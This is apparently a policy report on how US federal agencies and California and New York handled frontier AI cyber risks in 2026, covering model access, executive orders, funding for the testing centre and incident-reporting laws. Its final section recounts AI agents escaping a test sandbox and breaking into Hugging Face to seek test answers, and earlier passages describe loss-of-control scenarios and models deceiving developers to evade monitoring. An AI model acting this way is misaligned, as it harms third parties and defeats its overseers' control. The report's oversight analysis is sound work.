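Access seems to have depended more on each agency's own dealings with Anthropic than on any judgement about who needed the model. The NSA had the model even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, was among those negotiating access for civilian agencies. At least one bank, JPMorganChase, had it before the Treasury did.

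CISA was also poorly placed to press its case. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). One industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game". Companies that wanted to share information about threats no longer knew whom to call. Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so full staffing might not have solved the problem. Still, an agency without a leader or an AI specialist will usually be late to ask for access to a new AI model.

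When the model arrived, the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear rules for using it. Federal technology leaders had complained privately that the office had not properly briefed them on how to use it to search for flaws. CISA therefore had to wait longer than the nine weeks before it could make full use of the model.

### What the 2024 study of emergencies had warned about

Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. It used a method from military and pandemic planning, describing three plausible crises in detail and checking at each step who would notice and who would act.

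In the first scenario, a company uses a new model to automate its own AI research. The previous model had made research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it about ten times as fast. The safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses because it fears a less careful rival. Worried employees do not know which official to call. Within days or months, nobody at the company understands the experiments well enough to stay in control.

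In the second, a more cautious developer pauses work on a dangerous model until it has better safeguards. A foreign state then steals the weights with an insider's help. In the third, a company plans to publish the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, and relies on safeguards that some of its scientists doubt.

The first scenario requires detecting the acceleration before it gets out of control, and the researchers suggest monthly interviews with staff at the three to five leading developers. They say the government should then act within 48 hours to halt development, secure the weights and bring AI and security experts together. In the second scenario, almost all the useful work comes before the theft, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

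Mythos Preview was easier to deal with than any of these cases. The developer noticed the danger, nobody is known to have stolen the weights, and the people in charge chose caution. The gaps that appeared would therefore likely be worse if a company hid the problem or failed to see it. The table compares seven of the study's ten recommendations with the events of 2026.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
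|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | Anthropic briefed officials, but under no legal duty |
| A permanent unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert security advisers | The White House formed a task force after the announcement |
| More expertise in government | CISA had lost about a third of its staff |
| Response plans with clear triggers | Officials improvised; the June order called for a secret threshold, for cyber abilities only |
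| A clear division of responsibility | At least five bodies took part, and CISA's role shrank |
| Protection of model weights | A presidential memorandum of 5 June told security agencies to help developers protect data centres, as the Congressional Research Service notes |
| International coordination | The British institute published its own tests within a week |

The remaining recommendations were a hotline staffed by AI security specialists, regular emergency drills, and government auditors based inside AI companies, modelled on the inspectors at nuclear power stations. METR's staff had a similar role when they spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, but METR is a private body and Anthropic had invited it.

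The lack of a response plan and the unclear division of responsibility did the most visible damage. Better tests would have helped less, because several agencies already knew roughly what the model could do by late April. Wasil and colleagues had paid much attention to detection, which mostly worked in this case. The difficulty was deciding who should receive the model, in what order and for what purpose.

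### Executive Order 14409

The government tried to create such a procedure through the order that Trump signed on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register has one part on defending computer systems, with most of the work due within 30 days, and another on new models, with the work due within 60.

By 2 July, CISA was to issue binding instructions to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. It was also to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws was due by the same date. An earlier draft had already given CISA only a supporting role in the clearinghouse. Axios called this a shift from the agency's central role in warning about such flaws.

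By 1 August, the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) were to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult several others, including Commerce through the director of NIST. The NSA's director then decides whether a particular model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and CISA's director.

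The same officials were to design a framework through which a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. The developer could also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it before everyone else. The developer and the government could choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

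Participation is voluntary for developers. Agencies had firm deadlines but no new money. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in 2027. It also notes that the voluntary design leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

The order would have fixed some of April's problems if it had applied to Mythos Preview. The government would have had an agreed way to request the model, officials could have helped choose the first partners, and CISA would have had a formal role in the assessment. But the order gives access to "the Federal Government" without naming the agencies that should receive it, so the NSA could again have a model for weeks while CISA waits.

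The wording "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that gave officials one day would comply. A rule that gave the government a full month before anyone else could have delayed Anthropic's partners, who were repairing software several weeks before the announcement. It would be better to let officials and the most important software makers start at the same time, which the order allows but does not encourage.

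On 12 June, ten days after the order set out a voluntary approach, the government forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline over what Anthropic called a narrow way around their safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the handling of these models as a "pickup game", in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared set of facts. Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. The government may have had good reasons that it could not publish, but a developer deciding whether to show officials an unreleased model now has to consider that those officials might use what they learn to take it off the market.

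### A secret framework

The White House met its deadline for the framework, which was ready by 1 August, according to an official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor's sources said that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The White House would not comment on whether the public would ever see them.

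A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* makes two main criticisms of the order. The first is that the NSA helps write the test and its director alone decides who has passed, with no outside expert to catch mistakes that could delay a harmless product or let a dangerous model be released without safeguards. The second is that developers cannot see what officials are measuring or check that every company is treated alike, so they have less reason to volunteer.

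The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, run the tests. They would report whether a model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined, and the NSA would still decide. The memo puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards.

These centres would be independent of AI companies, which do not fund them, but less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, sponsors the four that the memo proposes. They would probably catch technical errors but might be slow to contradict the agency in public. Even the lowest first-year figure is twice what the US centre had available in 2026, which the Institute for Progress puts at about $15 million including a loan. The US centre already tests models and could do part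 of this work. Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend, because a developer that knew them could train a model to fail on purpose, but that argument does not apply to the rules for running the test.

The other criticism is that the order does not say who qualifies as a trusted partner. Early access to the best model is worth a great deal of money, and without published criteria, places may go to firms that already know the right officials. The memo cites a 2021 partnership between CISA and industry that never published clear conditions for joining and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. CISA's advisers later urged it to explain how others could join. The memo recommends that NIST take public comments and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running a water system. This proposal, the stronger of the two, would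 cost little and reveal no secrets.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay secret, but argues that smaller and open-source developers cannot follow a process they have never seen, and that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules. Officials have not publicly answered the substance of these complaints. The closest thing to an answer is in the order itself, which justifies a light, cooperative approach by the need to avoid burdening innovation.

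### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the AI industry and an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An accord presented in those terms is unlikely to require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and it will last only as long as both sides remain willing to cooperate. It may still help if it gives officials a contact at each company, which would have helped CISA in April.

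Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying that the force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It will also coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

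None of these tasks involves testing models, receiving reports or warning defenders. The membership does not suggest a monitoring body either, since Trump left CISA out. CBS News reported at the time that he would probably name Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as his "AI czar". The Force could still take on a monitoring role, because a group close to the president can settle disputes between agencies, and in April nobody quickly settled who should have the model. But its main purpose is to keep the United States ahead, so it would not welcome a warning that a leading American model should stay off the market for two months.

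### The case for an AI threat fusion centre

Hersman's own proposal, published in July, is a permanent centre where cleared staff from government and AI companies would combine what they know. Companies see suspicious requests to their models and their test results, while intelligence agencies know which groups are trying to build weapons and where they get stuck. Neither can judge the danger well alone, and the law and security rules make it hard for them to talk to each other.

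The centre would start with biology. Hersman argues that cyber defence already has information channels to build on. Attacks happen every day, defenders understand how a flaw leads to a break-in, and companies in many industries run centres for exchanging unclassified warnings. Biological attacks are rare, much of what the government knows about them is highly classified, and no comparable channel connects the government with AI developers. The law discourages companies from creating one, because sending the wrong technical finding to the wrong person can break export-control rules.

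The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that biology is the next problem. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. That uncertainty is a reason for the centre, because biological tests have to be indirect, and officials and companies would judge the results better if they had the same facts.

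Under the plan, companies would share capability findings and patterns of suspicious behaviour, but not records that identify users. The centre would write versions of secret reports that people without clearances could read, which matters because most vaccine makers, hospitals and DNA suppliers have few cleared staff. It would take its legal safeguards from the National Counterterrorism Center. Officials could not use the information to punish the companies that shared it, and after the events of June few companies would take part without that promise.

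The same promise might prevent other agencies from acting against a company, even if the centre warned them that the company was about to release a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. A narrow exception for imminent danger to life, written down in advance, would deal with this problem. Hersman also wants companies to share in governing the centre, which would give them some influence over how it describes their own products. Limiting companies to advice on procedures would reduce that influence.

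The response to Mythos Preview also shows that channels are not enough. Cyber defence had more channels than any other field, yet its main civilian agency waited nine weeks for the model. A biological centre would need a rule about which agencies get a dangerous model and how fast, as well as secure rooms and cleared staff. It would also join a crowded field that includes the US centre, the NSA, the Treasury's clearinghouse and the Super Intelligence Force. Hersman proposes filling the gap in classified information and leaving other work where it is. This is reasonable for biology, where the existing bodies do little.

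The proposal leaves open which agency would house the centre, how many staff it would have and what it would cost. Hersman hoped to use a 120-day deadline in the presidential memorandum of 5 June, which directed agencies to build partnerships with industry for sharing intelligence and jointly testing models. That deadline, counted from the memorandum's date, fell on 3 October, the day before Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force.

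## Attempts to enlarge the US centre by law, budget and emergency hiring

Someone would still have to test the models even if the government created a fusion centre like the one Hersman proposed. Mahmood describes the US centre as the government's highest concentration of AI talent, but it had only 20 to 30 full-time staff in March 2026. Members of Congress and several think tanks tried to enlarge it that year.

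### Four ways to enlarge an office

A law can establish an office, set its duties and grant things that a president cannot, such as a new exemption from public-records requests. But a law usually supplies no money, and passing one can take years unless there is an emergency. The House Science Committee approved a bill for a similar centre in the previous Congress, as Tech Policy Press reported, but it never became law.

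Congress already funds the US centre, which has no law of its own, through the yearly spending laws called appropriations. These pay for staff and computing, but the process is slow. The White House had prepared its request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so an increase in response to that model would normally have to wait for the 2028 budget.

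The executive can reassign people and tasks within days, as it did when Executive Order 14409 divided up the testing of cyber abilities, but it cannot provide new funding this way, and a successor can reverse the decision. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. This would bring at least a tenth of the centre's staff closer to the president without adding any expertise. The report also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, which would help explain how Cairncross could tell a Commerce office in June to stop publishing.

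Governments can hire outside specialists temporarily during a crisis without creating a permanent post for each. But even the faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) from LawAI, a legal research institute.

### What the House Science Committee approved

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the centre into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, was among its first cosponsors. A week later the House Science Committee approved a revised version by 29 votes to 0.

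The revised text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre inside NIST, under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre's main duties would be to:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
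- evaluate American and foreign models, and look for security flaws and foreign interference
- improve defences against jailbreaks, tampering and the copying of models
- help NIST write voluntary standards and find out whether companies follow them
- compare American progress in AI with that of foreign adversaries

The most useful change for early warning is permission to run classified tests under these agreements, since the centre has led only unclassified ones. The director would also have the right to join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

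Each year the Secretary would have to tell Congress which security-relevant abilities AI systems had gained or might plausibly gain soon. The report would give legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the centre's size, but an annual report is too infrequent to warn anyone of a capability jump.

The bill does less to set the centre up as a coordinator. The centre would support the exchange of information between companies and agencies, but the bill does not require it to sort findings by urgency or pass them to a defender by a deadline. The committee also approved a separate bill for a voluntary NIST programme and a national database to collect reports of AI flaws. That database would be more useful for faults in particular products than for reports of what a new model can do.

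Members added three subjects to Obernolte's bill by voice vote: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed the last, which would give the centre a reason to ask for evidence like the material METR examined at Anthropic, though the company could still refuse.

### Whom the safeguards protect

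Most of the safeguards protect companies. The director would gain no power to make or enforce rules, and the centre could publish information from a company only with that company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

These promises would make it easier for a developer to be frank about an unreleased model. But the last one, read literally, could prevent the government from acting on what it learned, and the bill has no exception for imminent danger. If the evidence behind the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 had come from voluntary tests under this bill, Anthropic could have argued in court that the bill barred officials from using it.

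The centre would get less protection from politicians. Its director could publish evaluations at his or her discretion, which would have strengthened the centre's position during the pause in June. Publications would have to follow NIST's internal review as far as practicable, a condition missing from an earlier draft from the U.S. House of Representatives. But the Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, and so could replace a director whose reports were unwelcome.

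The centre's legal basis would also expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, that basis would expire in December 2031, although the bill authorises money until September 2032.

### Fifteen experts and $20 million

The bill authorises $20 million a year. It lets the Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, which is under $300,000. Other staff would be on ordinary terms. Mahmood puts the top of the federal executive pay scale at $250,600 and the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry at more than $500,000. The special rate would therefore help recruitment a little, mainly among people who already wanted to work for the government.

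Obernolte thought both limits were too low. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he called the sum "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap of 15. He withdrew both. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, and he expected a better estimate before the full House voted. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill.

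Three weeks before the committee met, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a broader draft law authorising $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. Legislators evidently found the centre's funding harder to agree on than its existence.

Modern Action, a bill tracker, lists the committee's vote as the latest action on the bill. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will then have to reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority that month (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The unanimous vote is a good sign for a new version, though its funding and duties may change.

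The annual defence authorisation bill offers a quicker route. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and often attaches unrelated measures to it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Obernolte's bill would amend, became law as part of one of these bills. A provision in the defence bill could give the centre a statutory basis within weeks, but it would not supply money, because the defence bill is an authorising law too.

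### Authorising money and appropriating it

An authorising law permits a programme and often names a sum for it, but only an appropriations law lets an agency spend money. Congress could therefore give the centre $100 million or nothing, whether or not it passes Obernolte's bill.

The authorised figure still has some influence, because House rules let members object to spending above it, although the House often waives those rules. The bill is meant to strengthen the centre, but it would authorise $20 million, less than the $27 million that the Institute for Progress reports the White House requested for 2027. The request consisted of an $11 million base and $16 million more for rapid tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad.

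Spending laws rarely mention an office this small. They give NIST a large sum for research, and the spending committees issue an explanatory statement on how to divide it. The statement is not law, but agencies usually follow it because the same committees will write their next budget. The statement for 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre. Because "up to" sets only a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less than $10 million and still complied.

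The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of $81.06 billion for the departments and agencies it covers. Its introduction supports AI research at NIST in general terms, which does not entitle any particular office to money. The line for 2026 very nearly did, because it named an office and gave a figure.

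The House committee's version, which the House ordered printed on 15 May, would give NIST's research account $725 million, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The extra $16 million the White House wanted for the centre is about 2% of that. The House and Senate have to agree on one text before an agency receives anything. When they are late, Congress usually passes a stopgap law that holds agencies to the previous year's level, so an office promised an increase has to wait.

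The Commerce Department could have enlarged the centre moderately in 2026 without waiting for Congress, so the law was not the main obstacle. The Institute for Progress estimates that managers have considerable discretion over about 70% of NIST's research account, which it puts at roughly $1.1 billion. Raising the centre's budget from about $15 million to the $84 million the institute recommends would take about 9% of that flexible money. The department also has a fund for one-off costs, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could pay the centre to run tests for them. A large transfer would hurt other NIST laboratories, and the department would have to notify the spending committees.

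### The larger designs

| Plan | Staff | Annual budget | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre in 2026 | 20–30 full-time | About $15 million, including a loan | Voluntary agreements |
| Obernolte bill | Up to 15 specially paid experts, plus ordinary staff | $20 million authorised | Voluntary agreements; no power to make rules |
| Institute for Progress | About 150 in the larger version | $26 million or $84 million | Existing powers |
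| Mahmood | No target | $50–100 million | Voluntary company reports; quarterly briefings for security leaders |
| CAISI+ | 80–150 technical staff | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Direct warnings to the president; officials would study compulsory powers |

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration had already given the centre. For $26 million, the centre could run basic tests and write baseline standards. For $84 million, it could test more models more often and help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects. The larger budget includes $52 million for the four main lines of work, which would pay for about 150 people at the institute's assumed cost of about $350,000 each, including overheads. The institute budgets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, which looks low for an office that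 should give models long attempts at hard tasks.

The Federation of American Scientists' mid-2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes CAISI+, the most ambitious of these designs, which would include a high-security computing site cut off from outside networks. Some tests require a model's weights, which a foreign state could steal from a poorly defended government computer. The site could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but it would take a long time to build. Construction would start 12 to 18 months into the plan, and until then the centre would use the Energy Department's classified machines. This order is sensible because testers could begin work before anyone knew whether they needed their own site.

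The memo would also make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. This role would have been valuable in April 2026, when agencies were negotiating separately for access to Mythos Preview. The memo proposes that the White House study whether the centre needs the power to issue subpoenas, require incident reports or access models, rather than seek these powers immediately.

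Mahmood's plan comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. It would use the centre partly as a "technical strike team" that helps other agencies with AI. Companies would send the centre confidential, voluntary reports on where their research was heading, and the centre would brief security leaders every quarter. This comes close to continuous monitoring, but it depends on companies sharing forecasts they may prefer to keep from the government.

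The June 2026 proposals from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) focused on routines, such as monthly meetings between developers, the centre and the National Security Agency. These meetings would need little money and could start quickly.

### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

Mahmood also wants Congress to strengthen the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Secretary Marco Rubio created in 2025 to anticipate how adversaries might turn AI and other technologies into weapons. It reportedly has five divisions, covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Little is known about its size. The department requested 80 staff and $20.8 million for a predecessor in 2021, and Mahmood estimates that the current bureau is smaller.

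The bureau employs diplomats and security specialists and works closely with the State Department's intelligence office. It could therefore help the testing centre judge whether a foreign government or group is likely to use a new ability, which test scores cannot show. But the bureau was not created by statute, so a later Secretary could close it as easily as Rubio opened it. Mahmood argues that this uncertainty probably discourages recruits too. The remedy would be a law establishing the bureau and a regular way to share its findings with other agencies.

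### Agreement and objections

Any annual budget between $67 million and $100 million would fit both Mahmood's plan and the CAISI+ memo, and that range also includes the larger estimate from the Institute for Progress and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. The two plans differ in other ways. Mahmood wants a law that bars the centre from diversity work, while the CAISI+ memo leaves room for compulsory powers that many Republicans would reject. All three plans include competitive pay, and both Mahmood's plan and the CAISI+ memo also include faster hiring and a law authorising the centre. This agreement shows that a large increase is politically possible. It is weaker evidence that the amount is right, because all three plans compare the centre with Britain's better-funded institute, so their estimates are not independent.

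One objection to enlarging the centre is that it would duplicate other agencies' work. Under the June executive order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA already measure models' cyber abilities in secret. Obernolte's bill requires the director to avoid unnecessary overlap with NIST's other AI work, but it does not divide cyber testing between the centre and the National Security Agency. Funding biological tests would duplicate less existing work.

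Another worry is that a testing office will gradually become a licensing office, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft gives this some support. ArcaMax reports that the centre would have collected fees for licensing "Independent Verification Organizations", outside bodies that check AI systems. It would also have set up a way to report critical safety incidents. Licensing an auditor is much milder than licensing a model, but an office that collects fees from auditors benefits when Congress requires more audits. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Republicans said the draft's regulation could undermine innovation, and Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws.

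Stronger bills soon followed. On 23 July Obernolte and others proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another House bill, reported the same day, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

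A drift towards regulation is therefore plausible, but Congress would have to vote for each step. Keeping the centre small would not stop Congress from regulating, and it would leave whoever enforced the rules with fewer people who understood the models. A more immediate drawback of enlarging the centre is that it would still answer to the officials who interfered with it in 2026. A larger budget would be more useful if the centre also had a firm right to publish.

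### People take longer than money

Kratsios told Obernolte at a House hearing that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. LawAI's study, based on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, finds that pay is only one of several obstacles.

Suppose the centre discovers on 1 January that a new model can design dangerous proteins and asks an outside specialist to help. Hiring takes until April at the earliest and perhaps until July. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. Even if hiring and clearance both began on 1 January, the specialist might not see the most secret evidence until July or the following January. If open-weight models keep trailing closed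 ones by four to eight months, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability between May and September, before the specialist had seen all the evidence.

Three existing hiring powers help a little. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost, but they cannot borrow from AI companies. They can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, but these appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. "Schedule A" appointments, which bypass the normal competition for federal jobs, allow a wider range of work. But they provide no way to share the cost with an employer, so a well-paid researcher might face a large temporary pay cut.

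Many crises would require staff with security clearances, which only American citizens can obtain. Mahmood notes that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals. If so, the citizenship requirement excludes more than half of the people who know the newest models best. Past drug use can disqualify others or discourage them from applying.

Shares are a further problem because researchers at AI companies often receive much of their pay in stock or stock options. An official who holds shares in one developer could gain from a harsh finding about its rival, which could distort a warning, so conflict-of-interest rules may require the official to sell the shares or stay out of the case. Selling is unattractive for a job that lasts eight weeks, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell at all. It would be better to decide in advance which cases each specialist may handle than to relax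 the rules during an emergency.

Companies may also refuse to lend people during a crisis. If a developer's model caused the crisis, the government would want the same engineers the developer needed to contain it. Agencies might compete for the few specialists left, and hiring managers without technical knowledge might hire the wrong people.

LawAI's most comprehensive remedy is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists before a crisis, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Mahmood proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, with a pilot at the Pentagon for which Congress could authorise $100 million. Its members would be "special government employees", who can keep their usual jobs while serving for up to 130 days (26 working weeks) a year, long enough to help with most emergencies.

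Many people seem interested in public service. The U.S. Tech Force, a federal programme that hires about 1,000 technical fellows at a time for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Few of those people are likely to have tested a frontier model, so a reserve would still have to recruit specialists one by one. A pending Senate AI bill, S. 3952, also has a section on expanding the authority to hire critical technical experts.

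A reserve would reduce delay more than it would solve the problems of citizenship and shares. It could respond to warnings, but producing them requires people who test models routinely and can notice when one has improved. The permanent staff should therefore come first. Meanwhile, agencies could pay outside research organisations to keep experts on call, which LawAI recommends and which needs no new law. Such contracts avoid some hiring rules, but new ones take a long time to set up, so officials would need to sign them before an emergency.

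## Mandatory reports to state offices in California and New York

More money and staff would not give the US centre a legal right to information from developers. California and New York have passed laws that make some reports compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*, and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Neither state set up a testing body. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. New York's will go to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

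### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers frontier developers, defined as those that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's order. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a model and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

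The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

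A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours, according to Brookings. The urgent report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes, so the police might receive it before Cal OES does. An ordinary report needs only four items, including a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

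The whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed it to this group, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) presents this change as a serious weakening. A programmer who happens to see an alarming test result may not qualify. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting a breach of the law, but a model can gain a dangerous ability without anyone breaking a law.

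### What Cal OES has

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports and developers can file their internal-use summaries. The center that runs the portal already shares information about cyber threats with federal, state and local bodies and with companies, so its staff would know whom to call if a report described an attack on water utilities.

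It is harder to establish whether Cal OES can judge AI models. At least one specialist, Michael Chen, formerly at Oxford, has joined the office. He co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study came out in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, and still treats the triage of incident information as a choice California has to make.

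Cal OES's page on the portal doesn't state how many staff work on it or how many reports it has received. From 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised totals, so outsiders may soon learn whether anyone has used the system. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

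### New York's shorter deadline and stronger office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copied much of California's law, including its definition of a critical safety incident and what a report must contain. The main difference for early warning is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

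New York also designed a stronger office. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it will register developers, charge them fees to fund its work, issue regulations and publish an annual report on AI safety risks. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fees are a useful safeguard because they let the office, unlike the US centre, raise money from the companies it oversees. But only a handful of companies will pay, so the office may find it awkward to ask for a large increase.

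The power to make regulations may prove even more valuable, because the office could ask for more detail once it learned which reports were useless. But in early December 2026, no developer was yet required to send New York a report. Davis Polk, another law firm, described the office earlier in the year as "as-yet-unnamed", and the public still doesn't know its staffing or technical expertise.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

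In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from the open internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

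The California State Assembly's briefing paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

At first, the public could not tell what the government knew. Two days later, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

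Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local's account of the hearing does not mention a voluntary report from OpenAI either.

### Was a report really unnecessary?

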